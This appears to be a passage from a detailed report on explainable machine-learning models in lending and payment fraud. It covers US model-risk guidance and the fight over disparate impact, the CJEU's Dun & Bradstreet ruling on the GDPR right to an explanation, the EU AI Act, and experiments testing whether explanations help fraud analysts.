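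The best-known evidence that this form can lose little accuracy comes from a 2018 competition. FICO released data on about 10,000 applicants for home-equity credit lines, with 23 features each, and asked researchers to build a complex model and explain it. *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (Rudin and Radin, 2019) reports that a team from Duke University found less than a 1% difference in accuracy between neural networks and simple statistical methods. The team instead entered an interpretable model made of smaller models.

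That is one dataset, and FICO had already condensed the raw credit files into 23 well-chosen summaries, which may have left little room for a complex model to improve predictions. The difference was larger in Blattner and colleagues' data. XGBoost had an 87.1% chance of ranking a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter, against 82.0% for the logistic regression. The regression had far fewer features, though, so its simple form may account for only part of the gap. One company used just 20 features to make its model easier to interpret. The report doesn't identify that model's score, but all six company models scored between 84.4% and 87.1%, so it scored at most 2.7 points below XGBoost, a difference that might still matter to a large lender.

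*Unlocking the Black Box* (2025) argues that lenders can use complex models under existing regulation if they explain them with Shapley values and LIME. FinRegLab's tests support Shapley values much better than LIME. FinRegLab also argues that constraining a model can make it less accurate, whereas post-hoc tools such as these leave it unchanged, and that familiar models are less transparent than they look. For example, a developer with four similar measures of an applicant's card limits may keep two without knowing what the others would have added, and seldom documents the ones left out. A readable formula shows how the model computes the score but not why the developer chose those inputs. According to FinRegLab, most lenders combine constraints with post-hoc tools.

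### Independent validation

Before launch, a team that did not build the model looks for reasons not to use it. The team starts by recreating the model from the data, which is difficult when training involves randomness and the software keeps changing. It then tests the model on later data and makes small changes to the inputs to see whether the scores change sharply. Some banks also require a simpler model for comparison, and generally accept the complex one only if it predicts better.

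Validators use attributions and plots to judge whether the relationships in the model make business sense. Some also compare the applicants a new model would approve with those the old model approved, and use explanations to find out why particular groups would gain or lose.

The explanations also need checking. FinRegLab describes a test in which the bank replaces all the features behind one stated reason for a refusal with those of a randomly chosen strong applicant. The refused applicant's score should improve, and that reason should rank lower among the reasons for refusal. The bank can repeat the test with reasons left out of the letter, to see whether replacing the features behind any of them would have improved the score more.

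This last step would catch a letter that omits factors that do harm only in combination, as in the example from Shanklin and colleagues. It would still miss a pair of factors when either one alone triggers the whole penalty.

### Monitoring after launch

Defaults take up to two years to show, so banks also watch the applications for early signs of trouble. A common measure is the population stability index, which compares the current distribution of a feature with its distribution when the bank built the model:

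$$\text{PSI}=\sum_i (a_i-e_i)\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

The bank divides the feature's values into ranges. For each range *i*, *e* is the share of applicants who fell into it originally and *a* is the share now. If the share of applicants using more than 80% of their credit rises from 20% to 30%, and all other applicants are grouped into a single range, the index is about 0.05. Many banks treat anything below 0.1 as a minor change.

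In a model with hundreds of features, some will always be drifting, and most of them barely affect the score. FinRegLab reports that banks may therefore give more weight to the most predictive features when they monitor drift, which is a modest but practical use for explanations. Some banks also track how often each refusal reason appears. A sudden rise in refusals for recent credit inquiries could mean that a marketing campaign has attracted different applicants, or that there is a problem in the data. The bank can't tell which from the reasons alone. In the earlier tests, Blattner and colleagues found that some tools could account for a significant part of the change in a model's predictions and accuracy on later data, while others did no better than randomly chosen features.

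### The April 2026 bank guidance

Until April 2026, US banks organized this work around SR 11-7, guidance issued in 2011. The Federal Reserve and the other federal bank regulators then replaced it with new guidance, which the Fed numbers SR 26-2. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced the change in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). The bulletin still lists testing, validation, monitoring and clear responsibilities as principles of good practice. But the regulators expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI, and banks won't face supervisory criticism for not following it.

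The regulators also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, which Blattner and colleagues had cited for the expectation that each relationship in a credit model should be intuitive and defensible. The plots and constraints are largely meant to meet that expectation.

The regulators argue that a practice suited to one bank may be wrong for another, and that the effort should match the risk. This is reasonable for a small bank with a simple model. But validation teams now have less leverage over developers who want to launch on time, because they can no longer warn them that examiners will object. Banks still have their own money at stake, and the law, not just guidance, requires them to give refused applicants accurate reasons. FinRegLab's framework describes practices that developed under the 2011 guidance, and it is too early to know how many will continue without it.

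### Looking for discrimination

A list of important features does not show whether a model discriminates. Suppose credit utilization is the largest factor in most refusals, but men and women use the same share of their credit limits. Utilization then contributes nothing to any gap between their approval rates. Length of credit history may contribute less to each score but still cause most of the gap if the women in the data have shorter histories.

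Attributions become more useful when reviewers compare groups. If they use the same reference record for everyone, they can average each feature's Shapley value separately for men and women. The differences between these averages, added across all features, equal the gap in average log-odds. But a feature that causes a large gap may still predict repayment well for both groups. US regulators long applied the effects test, also called disparate impact, to such cases. It allowed a policy with unequal effects only if the policy met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way.

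Reviewers therefore search for another model that predicts about as well with smaller group differences. Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants, and an alternative with the same accuracy approves 60% and 48%. The lender would struggle to show that it needs the first model. Reviewers can compare the two using approval rates and accuracy, without an explanation of either model. They often have alternatives to consider because many different models can be about equally accurate, as the 100 retrained credit card models were in Lin and Wang's study.

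Blattner and colleagues tested the obvious way to find an alternative, which is to remove the features that cause most of the gap between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones. Some tools identified features that accounted for much of this gap. But dropping the few features that companies recommended removing did not significantly improve fairness, and it significantly reduced accuracy. A likely reason is that the remaining features carried much of the same information.

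Automated searches worked better. One method trains the model to reduce prediction errors and group differences at the same time. Another trains a second model to predict an applicant's group from the score, and penalizes the credit model when the prediction is correct. These methods produced models with different balances of accuracy and fairness, from which a lender could choose. The complex models in the study also generally had smaller group differences than the simple ones, which weakens the fairness argument for simple models. However, different measures of disparity ranked the models differently, and the researchers had to infer race from names and addresses.

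### The dispute over the effects test

The CFPB's rule against the effects test took effect on 21 July 2026. Lenders still may not treat applicants differently because of race, sex or another protected characteristic, or deliberately use a neutral-looking feature as a stand-in for one. Cooley notes that state laws, and the Fair Housing Act for home loans, may still make lenders liable for unintended effects.

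Two non-profits and two companies that test lending models for discrimination sued in federal court in Washington on 27 May, before the rule took effect. One of the companies, SolasAI, had taken part in FinRegLab's tests. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) sets out their case and quotes the CFPB's reasons to dispute them.

The CFPB mainly argues that the text of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorize claims based on effects, and that there is therefore no need to consider the law's purpose. It adds that the threat of such claims may deter lenders from policies that would widen access to credit and may push them to balance outcomes by race, which could be unconstitutional.

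The plaintiffs reply that the law forbids discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics, and that in 1971 the Supreme Court read similar words in employment law to cover discriminatory effects. Regulators had interpreted the credit law this way since 1977, and Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited it to intentional discrimination. The plaintiffs also say that the CFPB gave no example of racial balancing from the past five decades, and that removing an unnecessary barrier helps every borrower the barrier kept out.

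The complaint understates the strength of the CFPB's textual argument. When the Supreme Court accepted claims based on discriminatory effects under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, it relied partly on a phrase about making housing unavailable, and the credit law has no equivalent. The fear of racial balancing is harder to reconcile with how reviewers work, at least when they compare finished models and choose among equally accurate ones. It is a stronger objection to methods that use race during training, and the companies in FinRegLab's study disagreed about how far the law allowed them to use race in this way.

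Under the new rule, a reviewer focuses less on a model's results and more on the lender's intentions. Attributions can show that a feature acts as a stand-in for race, but the reviewer has to consult documents and people to learn why the lender included it. The National Fair Housing Alliance says comments from industry groups suggest that lenders may also stop their voluntary searches for fairer models, for fear that the CFPB would treat the search itself as discrimination. The two testing companies say they have already lost work.

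## The Dun and Bradstreet judgment and the European right to an explanation

In the European Union, people rejected on the basis of a credit model get their right to an explanation mainly from data protection law, not lending law. In the leading case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month phone contract because Dun & Bradstreet, which sells credit assessments, had automatically rated her as not creditworthy. She asked for the reasons. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, ruled on her case in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), more than five years after she first won in court.

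The customer, called CK in the court papers, first complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of its assessment. The company sued, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything it had not already told her. It had given CK a score and said that certain socio-demographic data about her had received "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian federal court found that she could not tell from this how the company had arrived at the score. The ruling became final, but the City of Vienna refused to enforce it because it thought the company had done enough, although the company had sent CK nothing new.

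CK went to the Vienna Administrative Court, which asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert listed the personal data behind each factor (such as CK's date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula, the value CK received on each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the information.

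The Vienna court had reason to want such a check, because the score the company had disclosed indicated that CK's credit standing was very good, yet she had been refused on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month. The court asked the CJEU how much the company had to tell her, and whether she was entitled to enough detail to check that the information was accurate.

### The two GDPR articles and the SCHUFA judgment

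Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person have a human intervene, state her view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision, and to information about its significance and likely consequences.

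The GDPR mentions a right to an explanation of a particular decision only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble rather than the articles, and lawyers argued for years about whether the right existed.

It was also unclear who makes the decision when one company computes a score and another acts on it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal scholarship website, breaks Article 22 into three conditions: there must be a decision about a person, it must be solely automated, and it must affect her significantly. The first condition was in doubt in a dispute over SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit agency, because SCHUFA only supplied a score and the lender refused the loan. The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. On that basis, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on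 it.

Without that ruling, an applicant could have been unable to get an explanation from either company. The lender usually doesn't know how the agency computes the score, and the agency could have replied that it had made no decision. Whether a lender draws strongly on the score is still open to argument. A lender that combines the score with its own income checks and often departs from it probably does not meet that test, but outsiders can rarely see how often a lender departs from the score.

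### What the company has to explain

In CK's case, the CJEU settled the older argument by finding "a genuine right to an explanation" in Article 15(1)(h). It reasoned mainly from the article's purpose, since CK can't usefully contest a decision or give her view of it without knowing the reasons. The judges also compared translations of the word "meaningful". The Dutch word means useful, the Romanian relevant and the Spanish significant, while the English and German words can also mean easy to understand. The judges treated these meanings as complementary, so information that is accurate but unreadable isn't enough.

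The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The expert's list was therefore too long and still insufficient, because CK could have received the formula without getting an explanation. A company cannot use a model's complexity as an excuse for not explaining it, a position the CFPB also took in its withdrawn circular on US lenders.

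The minimum content of the explanation is less clear. Under the judgment, the explanation must allow the person to understand *which* of her data the company used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must also be able to understand *how* the company used them. Only the judgment is binding, so a company might try to provide only a list of data categories. That should not be enough, because a list does not describe a procedure or a principle.

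The words "actually applied" matter most for the contradiction the Vienna court noticed. If Dun & Bradstreet never sent CK the profile it had made for the phone operator, she can obtain it under her ordinary right to see her data. If the company calculated two results in different ways, it must explain why they differ and how it reached the one behind the refusal. The CJEU does not decide the dispute itself, so it left the Vienna court to apply this to CK's case.

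### Showing what different data would have changed

The judges suggested that the Vienna court could find an explanation sufficiently clear if the company told CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a commentary from a Swiss centre for banking law, calls this approach a good method and cites a 2018 article by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell that proposed counterfactual explanations for use under the GDPR. Arthur Cox (2025), an Irish law firm, advises companies that score creditworthiness to have such information ready. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), from a consumer law blog, treats this information as a requirement for every explanation. The judgment doesn't support that reading, since it only says what a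 court "could" accept.

The car loan applicant from the US example shows how much this form leaves open. Her log-odds of default were −1.0, and the lender refused anyone above −2.0. With the reference record's utilization, her log-odds would have been −2.4, and the lender would have approved her. With her own utilization but without the new accounts and the collection, they would have been −2.2, and the lender would also have approved her. If only the collection were removed, they would have been −1.4, and the lender would still have refused her. All three statements are true and describe how a variation in her data affects the result, but only the second and third would lead her to the debt that isn't hers.

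A credit agency has a further difficulty because it often doesn't set the threshold. It can tell an applicant that a lower card balance would have added 30 points to her score, but the phone operator decides whether 30 more points would have been enough for a contract. The CJEU gives a credit profile as an example of the result that a company must explain, so an agency can probably comply by describing what would have changed the score. The applicant would then have to ask the operator about its threshold.

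### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied access that would reveal one. The CJEU held that a member state cannot fix the outcome in advance. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the applicant receives. It may pass on all or part of the information, but the balancing should not end with the applicant learning nothing.

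The expert's comparison list would go through the same procedure, since it contains other people's scores. CK therefore has no automatic right to the material she would need to check the company's explanation herself. An official or judge may check it for her. This protects the company's method, but the check is only useful if that person has the time and skill to test a scoring model.

The consumer law blog regards the judgment as a step forward because agencies had long refused to reveal how they weight data, but only a first step because consumers still can't demand the weights directly. Arthur Cox finds the duty to hand over secrets "concerning" for companies and hopes they can avoid it by giving a simple explanation at the outset. That is a sensible incentive if the explanation is a good one, but a regulator who never sees the model can't easily tell whether it is.

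### How the European right differs from the US letter

A US lender has to offer reasons whether a model or a loan officer turned the applicant down. In Europe, the applicant has to request an explanation of her own case, and the company normally has a month to reply. Companies must also give her general information about the logic of automated decisions when they collect her data, but they do this before deciding her case, so it can't explain a refusal. If a person made the real decision, the right to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h) may not apply.

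The GDPR's right of access and the US letter are both meant to expose errors, but the CJEU tied the explanation mainly to the right to contest the decision. An applicant who succeeds under Article 22 may get a human review, whereas the US notice rule gives her no right to a second decision.

The European standard requires a deeper explanation than the US one but gives less guidance on what to include. A US letter can simply list "length of residence" as a reason, but that phrase alone would hardly describe the principles a model applied. European law does not require companies to identify the *principal* reasons, as US law does, and it provides no sample form or example of how to select factors. A European company could therefore describe its scoring method fairly and at length without making it obvious that one item, such as an old unpaid bill, accounted for most of the refusal. A list of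 four ranked reasons may be more useful to a person who wants to find an error quickly.

A newer EU law narrows some of these gaps for loans. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* points to Article 18 of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive. National laws were due to apply it from 20 November 2026. The article covers creditworthiness assessments that involve automated processing, even if a person makes the final decision. The borrower can ask the lender for a clear explanation, give her own view and request a review.

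### The AI Act and its exception for fraud detection

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds another right. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses of AI, including evaluating people's creditworthiness and establishing their credit score. Under Article 86, a person can ask the organization that used a high-risk system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

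Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, so it can cover a decision by a loan officer who relied on a score. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so cases like CK's fall under the GDPR. CDBF expects that courts may use the Dun & Bradstreet judgment to interpret Article 86.

The credit entry in Annex III excludes systems used to detect financial fraud, so a customer whose payment is blocked by a fraud model can't rely on that entry to demand an explanation under Article 86. The obvious argument for the exclusion is that a detailed explanation could help a fraudster get the next payment through. But the exclusion also frees fraud models from other high-risk duties, such as record-keeping and human oversight, which would reveal very little to fraudsters. The boundary may also be hard to draw. A lender that rejects a loan application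 because a model suspects a false identity could argue that it used a fraud system, even though the applicant was denied credit.

The GDPR contains no such general exclusion. If a bank's model automatically closes someone's account on suspicion of fraud, the effect is probably significant enough for Articles 15 and 22 to apply, whereas the effect of one declined online purchase probably isn't. However, Recital 71 accepts that laws may authorize automated decisions to monitor and prevent fraud, and trade secrecy may limit what the customer learns.

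An amendment to the EU's AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026 and delayed most duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the systems covered by the delay.

Whether the delay covers Article 86 is uncertain. The postponed duties are in Chapter III of the Act, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes that the Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026. On that reading, applicants can already use Article 86. But the rule that makes the Annex III systems high-risk is also in Chapter III, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the 2027 date for systems classified under that rule. If these systems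 don't count as high-risk until then, Article 86 has nothing to apply to before that date. The second reading seems more natural, but a court may have to decide.

### Proposals to change Article 22

The GDPR articles themselves have not changed. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in a separate bill on data rules. Its version would have stated when companies may take solely automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also have let companies treat such a decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would weaken a prohibition that has limited exceptions.

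The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, have changed their position over time. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early Council text that appeared to drop the change to the structure of Article 22. A later draft of 21 May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), reworded the article but kept it as a right. Its preamble retained the Commission's idea that a company may automate a decision a human could also take.

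The same draft could also affect requests like CK's in another way. The Commission wanted to let companies refuse access requests from people who abuse the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A lender might have tried to use that wording against a borrower who wanted an explanation to help challenge a refusal of credit. The May draft replaced it with a requirement that the company demonstrate an abusive intention. One example of abuse is offering to withdraw a request in return for some benefit.

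The Council of the EU announced an agreed position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament can begin once the Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, netzpolitik.org, 2026). MLex reports that a draft by the Parliament's lead committees largely preserves the existing safeguards on automated decisions (*Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026). Until the two sides agree, the judgment in CK's case rests on the same text as before.

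### When the company chooses the explanation

All of these rights assume that an honest explanation enables the applicant to object. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt and colleagues (2022) argue that post-hoc explanations do not do this in adversarial contexts, where the giver and receiver of an explanation have opposed interests. A lender wants an accurate model and explanations that nobody can contest, while a refused applicant wants grounds to contest the refusal.

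Bordt and colleagues base their argument on the claim that a model's decision has no single correct explanation. A model's features describe a person only coarsely and incompletely, so an explanation can't mention the illness behind a missed payment if no feature records it. Even with the same features, different methods, settings and reference records produce different explanations, and nothing in the model determines which is correct, so the company can choose among them. Bordt and colleagues think this freedom is large enough to produce incontestable explanations even if the company never deliberately tunes them.

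In the car loan example, the lender can explain the refusal by the applicant's utilization alone. This explanation is true and satisfies the CJEU's suggestion about varied data, and she can't dispute it because her card balances are correct. Explanations that mention the collection are just as true but invite a complaint. A lender that always reports the fewest changes needed to reverse a refusal would leave out the collection, even if no one meant to hide it.

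Evidence from credit models is mixed on how much freedom companies have in practice. The choice of comparison applicants often changed the leading reason in Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, but the better tools in FinRegLab's tests mostly agreed. A company that must use a tool that passes such tests has fewer explanations to choose from than the general argument suggests, though it can still choose the reference record.

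Regulators could reduce the choice further by prescribing the method and the comparison group. Making companies fix both in advance would help less, because a lender could still pick a convenient method for all applicants, and someone would have to examine it. The CJEU's wording helps a little, because an explanation drawn from a simple stand-in model, as LIME produces, arguably does not describe the principles "actually applied". But several accounts of the real model can meet that standard, and the judgment gives no rule for choosing among them.

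A lender could also give the applicant several explanations instead of one. If it listed every small set of changes that would have led to approval, one of those sets would involve the collection. But the list could become very long for a model with hundreds of features, and it would reveal more of the model to people who want to game it.

Using an inherently interpretable model solves only part of the problem. An expert can check the company's account of a table of points in minutes, but the lender still has to choose which factors to name, and even the two official US methods can select different ones. This freedom to choose exists partly because the account has to be shortened, since the CJEU requires it to be concise.

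A court or data protection authority with access to the model can run its own tests and doesn't have to trust the company's explanation. Bordt and colleagues could fairly answer that the authority would then be relying on the tests, not the explanation. Still, an authority is unlikely to examine a refusal unless somebody complains, and even a poor explanation can give a person grounds to complain. CK had a case partly because a very good score made no sense alongside a refusal over €10 a month. If the company had chosen its explanation more carefully, she might have had no grounds to challenge it.

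The argument is much weaker when both sides want the same answer. A retailer gains nothing by misleading its own fraud analysts about why a payment looks suspicious, so if the explanation it gives them fails, there must be some other reason.

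## Two experiments with payment fraud analysts

Fraud analysts have no conflict of interest with the retailer that employs them, so post-hoc explanations should have a good chance of helping them. Two experiments at the large online retailer described earlier tested whether the explanations helped.

The retailer scores payments with a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, and its analysts review payments with scores in the middle band. Both experiments used real payments from this band, made in autumn 2019, and the same three professional analysts. The analysts first judged payments from the transaction record alone, then with the score added, and finally with the score and an explanation that listed six features.

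The explanations came from LIME and from two tools for models built from decision trees. TreeSHAP quickly calculates Shapley values for such models. TreeInterpreter follows the payment down each tree and, at each split, attributes the change in predicted risk to the feature used for that split.

### The 2021 experiment

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) used 200 payments for each of the first two stages and 300 for each tool. The analysts had to accept or refuse each payment. The researchers selected the payments so that half were fraudulent, so guessing would have been right about half the time.

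| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Honest payments refused | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Record and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| With TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

Analysts were faster with the score than with the record alone, but less accurate, and hardly better than chance. Both differences were significant at the 10% level that Jesus and colleagues had chosen, though the drop in accuracy (p = 0.08) would not have been significant at the more common 5% level. Analysts were also significantly faster with each explanation than with the record alone.

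Only the comparison with the score alone isolates the effect of the explanations, and it showed no significant difference in accuracy or time. Jesus and colleagues still wrote in their abstract that all the tools improved accuracy over the score alone, and Amarasinghe and colleagues later mistakenly described that gain as statistically significant. However, the experiment could easily have missed a real gain, because Jesus and colleagues had planned the third stage to detect differences of 15 points, and the observed gains were between 5 and 9.

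The tools also explained the same score differently. On average, LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5% of their features, or between one and two of the six, while TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53%. LIME listed the same feature for almost 90% of payments, so its explanations often looked alike. The analysts were less inclined to agree that LIME helped them decide faster, and they were slowest with it of the three tools.

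### Measuring mistakes in money

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same analysts and new payments, and tried to make it more like the analysts' real job. They kept the middle band's actual fraud rate of 15% and let analysts escalate a suspicious payment to a senior colleague, as they can at work. They used 500 payments for each condition.

They also stopped treating all errors as equal. At a fraud rate of 15%, an analyst who approved everything would be right 85% of the time without catching a single fraud. Accuracy also ignores the size of a payment, and this retailer considers a missed fraud much worse than a refused customer. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore measured percent dollar regret, the share of possible revenue that the retailer loses through wrong decisions:

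$$\text{PDR}=\frac{(\beta+\delta\lambda)\,V_{\text{honest, refused}}+\alpha\,V_{\text{fraud, approved}}}{(1+\lambda)\,V_{\text{honest}}}$$

Each *V* is the total dollar value of a group of payments: the honest ones the analyst refused, the frauds the analyst approved, and all the honest ones. The other symbols are assumptions about this retailer:

- *λ* = 3 is the customer's future business, as a multiple of the current payment. Customers came back 2.3 times a year on average.
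- *β* = 0.5 is the chance that a wrongly refused customer gives up on the purchase instead of trying another card. The data could not settle this figure, so both outcomes got equal odds.
- *δ* = 0.1 is the chance that the refused customer never returns.
- *α* = 3 is the cost of a missed fraud, as a multiple of the payment. It covers the refund, the lost goods, card company charges and the risk of attracting more fraud.

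(Both versions of the paper give *α* as −3. In the formula as printed, that would make missed fraud reduce the regret, so the sign must be a slip.)

Wrongly refusing an honest $100 payment then costs the retailer $80, and approving a fraudulent one costs $300. Suppose an analyst reviews 20 payments of $100 each, 17 of them honest, and refuses two honest payments and approves a fraudulent one. The retailer loses $460 of a possible $6,800, a regret of 6.8%. Amarasinghe and colleagues assumed that the senior colleague always decides an escalated payment correctly but takes ten minutes, which they added to the decision time. They report that their findings held when they varied the assumed values.

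### Placebo explanations

A list of red and green features might change how analysts work even if its content is worthless, for example by making them look more carefully. Amarasinghe and colleagues tested for this with two kinds of placebo. The random explanations listed features picked at random from those the model used, so they looked plausible. The irrelevant explanations listed facts with no bearing on fraud, such as that the card number ended in 4 or that the shipping address contained "ave". In both, the features were colored red or green at random.

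The preprint and the version published in 2024 give the same results:

| What the analysts saw | Regret | Average time | Frauds caught | Honest payments refused | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record only | 9.5% | 79.2 s | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% |
| Record and score | 8.9% | 51.3 s | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 s | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 s | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% |
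| With LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 s | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 56.3 s | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| With irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 62.2 s | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% |

The score saved the analysts 28 seconds per payment. About 22 of those seconds came from a drop in escalations from 5.9% to 2.2% of payments, at ten minutes per escalation. Accuracy rose significantly, from 76.6% to 82.2%, because the analysts refused fewer honest customers. But they caught no more fraud, and missed fraud is the more expensive error, so regret barely changed.

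None of the real explanations significantly changed regret, the share of frauds caught or the escalation rate compared with the score alone. TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower, by 16 and 14 seconds. Speed is one of the two things the retailer judges its analysts on, so on this evidence it would do better to show the score without either explanation.

The placebo explanations, which used random features, did about as well as the real ones. Regret was 9.0% with the placebos, lower than with any of the real tools, although the difference could be chance. If the real explanations had been useful to the analysts, replacing them with random ones should have made decisions worse. The comparison is weaker because the placebos came last. By then the analysts may have learned to ignore explanations, as Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest, which would have left the placebos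 less able to make decisions worse.

The share of frauds caught fell from 49% with the score alone to about 39% with the real explanations. But 500 payments at a fraud rate of 15% include only about 75 frauds, so the drop is from roughly 37 frauds to 29. With so few frauds, we can't tell whether the explanations did harm or the drop was luck, and we can't rule out a modest benefit.

### More confidence without better decisions

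After each payment, the analysts rated their confidence in their decision. Amarasinghe and colleagues report that the analysts were sure 12% of the time with only the record and 24% with the score. With explanations, the figure was 27% for TreeSHAP, 33% for TreeInterpreter and 36% for LIME, and the increases for TreeInterpreter and LIME were significant. The published version gives the combined increase as over 10 points, but these figures give an average increase of 8. The analysts also rated their information as better when they had explanations.

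An analyst who is truly more certain should need to ask a senior colleague less often, but explanations did not reduce escalations. Jesus and colleagues could not have detected this gap between what analysts reported and what they did, because they had asked about explanations only in the conditions that included them.

The analysts could tell sensible explanations from the random and irrelevant placebos, but this made no measurable difference to their decisions. With the placebos, their confidence fell back to about its level with the score alone. They also rated the quality of their information lower than when they had seen only the record, although the record and the score were still on the screen.

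LIME had the highest ratings for both confidence and information, so a retailer that chose a tool by asking its analysts would probably have picked it. But LIME also had the highest regret. The same three analysts had liked it least in the first experiment. The questions were different, but the reversal is still evidence against choosing tools by survey.

### Why the conclusions differ

Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the contrast with the first experiment mainly to that experiment's artificial fraud rate and its use of accuracy as a measure. Analysts who expect fraud in about one payment in seven will probably approve too many payments when half are fraudulent. This fits the first experiment, in which analysts never caught more than 36% of the frauds.

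The new measure cannot explain the whole difference between the two experiments' results. If the second experiment's costs and fraud rate are applied to the first experiment's error rates, and all payments are treated as equal in value, regret is about 14% with the score alone and 11.5% to 12.5% with explanations, so explanations would still have looked helpful. In the second experiment, explanations would have looked useless by the old measure too, because accuracy was 81% to 83% with or without them.

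Analysts who saw only the score caught 25% of frauds in the first experiment and 49% in the second, a larger rise than for analysts given explanations, who went from between 26% and 31% to about 39%. An unusually low result for the score alone in 2021 would have made every explanation look good by comparison. The low result could have been due to chance, or the analysts may have needed time to get used to the score.

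Neither experiment found that explanations significantly improved on the score alone, so their results on explanations conflict less than Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest. Their results do conflict on the score itself, which significantly lowered accuracy in the first experiment and significantly raised it in the second.

### Three analysts and a band of uncertain payments

The three participants were all the analysts available for this work at the retailer, but they are a weak basis for predictions about other teams. With so few people, the researchers couldn't give explanations to some analysts and withhold them from others. Everyone went through the stages in the same order, so the effect of explanations is mixed with the effects of practice and fatigue. Amarasinghe and colleagues found that the differences in speed remained after adjusting for the analyst and the value of the payment.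 This adjustment accounts for one analyst being much faster than the others, but not for an order effect shared by all three.

The analysts also had little time with each tool and, unlike at work, received no feedback on their decisions. An analyst who found out which payments were fraudulent might learn when an explanation deserves attention.

The choice of payments also limits the conclusions. The model's predictions in the middle band are uncertain, and its explanations there may be less clear-cut than for a very high score, so the results may not apply to a hospital that uses explanations for its highest-risk patients. But people can add the most in uncertain cases, and a company that reviews only those cases needs explanations that work on them.

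### Simulated analysts

One simple way to check for a missed benefit is to replace the analysts with a model. In *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained random forests to recognize fraud from what the analysts had seen: the record, the score and one tool's explanation. Each forest was trained on 1,000 payments and tested on 500 from the second experiment. Explanations are computed from the record and the fraud model, so they contain no new facts about the payment. But they could still help a forest trained on few examples by showing which parts of the record strongly affected the score of the fraud model, which was trained on far more data.

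Regret was 9.7% without explanations, 7.1% with TreeInterpreter, 8.1% with TreeSHAP and 10.3% with LIME. The margins of error overlapped widely, so Martin and colleagues concluded that no tool did better than giving no explanations, which matched the result for people. This agreement is weak evidence, because two studies with wide margins of error can easily both find no difference. On individual payments, the simulated analysts predicted the real ones' decisions no better than the fraud score did.

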